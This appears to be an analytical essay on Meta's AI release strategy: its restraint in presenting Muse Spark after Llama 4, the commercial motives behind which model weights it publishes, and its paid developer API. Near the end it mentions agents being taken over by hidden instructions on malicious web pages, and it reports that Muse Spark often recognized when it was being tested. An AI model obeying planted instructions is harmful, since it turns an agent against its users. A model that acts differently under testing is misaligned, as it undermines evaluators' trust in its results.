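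Meta introduced Muse Spark more modestly than Llama 4. The model led on some health and image benchmarks, but Meta acknowledged gaps in coding and agentic work, and presented the release as proof that a redesigned system worked well enough to build larger models on. It also published its methods for comparing the model with rivals. Meta was still behind at the time and had been much further behind while building the model. If being behind made it cut corners, we would expect more exaggeration, so the memory of Llama 4 better explains the restraint.

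That restraint may not have lasted. In September Wang said Muse Spark 1.3 was competitive with Claude Fable 5.1, a claim Constantin considered hard to check. A month later, when people doubted that Muse Wonder had reached parity, Wang told them to try it and judge for themselves. By then, though, parity was more plausible than it would have been in 2025.

Meta's damaged reputation is a poor explanation for its tests of weapons risks. Llama 4's critics complained mainly about benchmark scores and disappointing performance, and Meta could have answered them without testing whether Muse Spark would help someone make a biological weapon.

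### Selling access

In 2024 Zuckerberg argued that publishing Llama did not hurt Meta's revenue the way it would hurt a company that sold access to its models, because Meta earned its money from advertising. But Fortune points out that while Llama gave Meta influence over other developers, its rivals captured more revenue by selling access to their models.

Meta's spending gave it more reason to want that revenue. In the October interview, Zuckerberg recalled that at the end of 2025, before he and Wang had seen the new models, they were about to commit something like $100 billion or $200 billion. That December, Bloomberg reported that Meta planned to charge for a closed model. The web address of Meta's July 2026 announcement of Muse Spark 1.1 includes the name of its new paid service for developers, the Meta Model API.

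Meta's commercial interests explain its choice of which weights to publish better than falling behind does. The added-risk claim could justify withholding Muse Wonder, but not Muse Ember, a small model for routine tasks. Commercial interests could explain withholding both, since Meta sells access to both.

Patience thinks the open releases have a commercial purpose as well, which is to distribute Meta's AI on hardware the company does not control. This fits Muse Glimmer, which runs on a personal computer, and Muse Spark Open, which Meta optimized for Apple's desktops.

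An explanation that covers both open and closed releases could become too flexible to test, but if this one is right, Meta won't publish the weights of a model it is still selling as its best. Its August promise to publish Muse Spark 1.2 came close to contradicting this, but Meta had better models to sell by the time it released the weights.

Selling access may also have improved safety in one respect. Meta made Muse Spark 1.1 much better at resisting hidden instructions before it let outside developers connect the model to their own tools. Few businesses would pay for an agent that a malicious web page could easily take over, but they have much less reason to care whether it can explain how to make a biological weapon.

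The desire for revenue can't explain the uplift studies on Llama 3.1, which Meta gave away. It also doesn't explain why Meta disclosed at Muse Spark's launch that the model often recognized when it was being tested.
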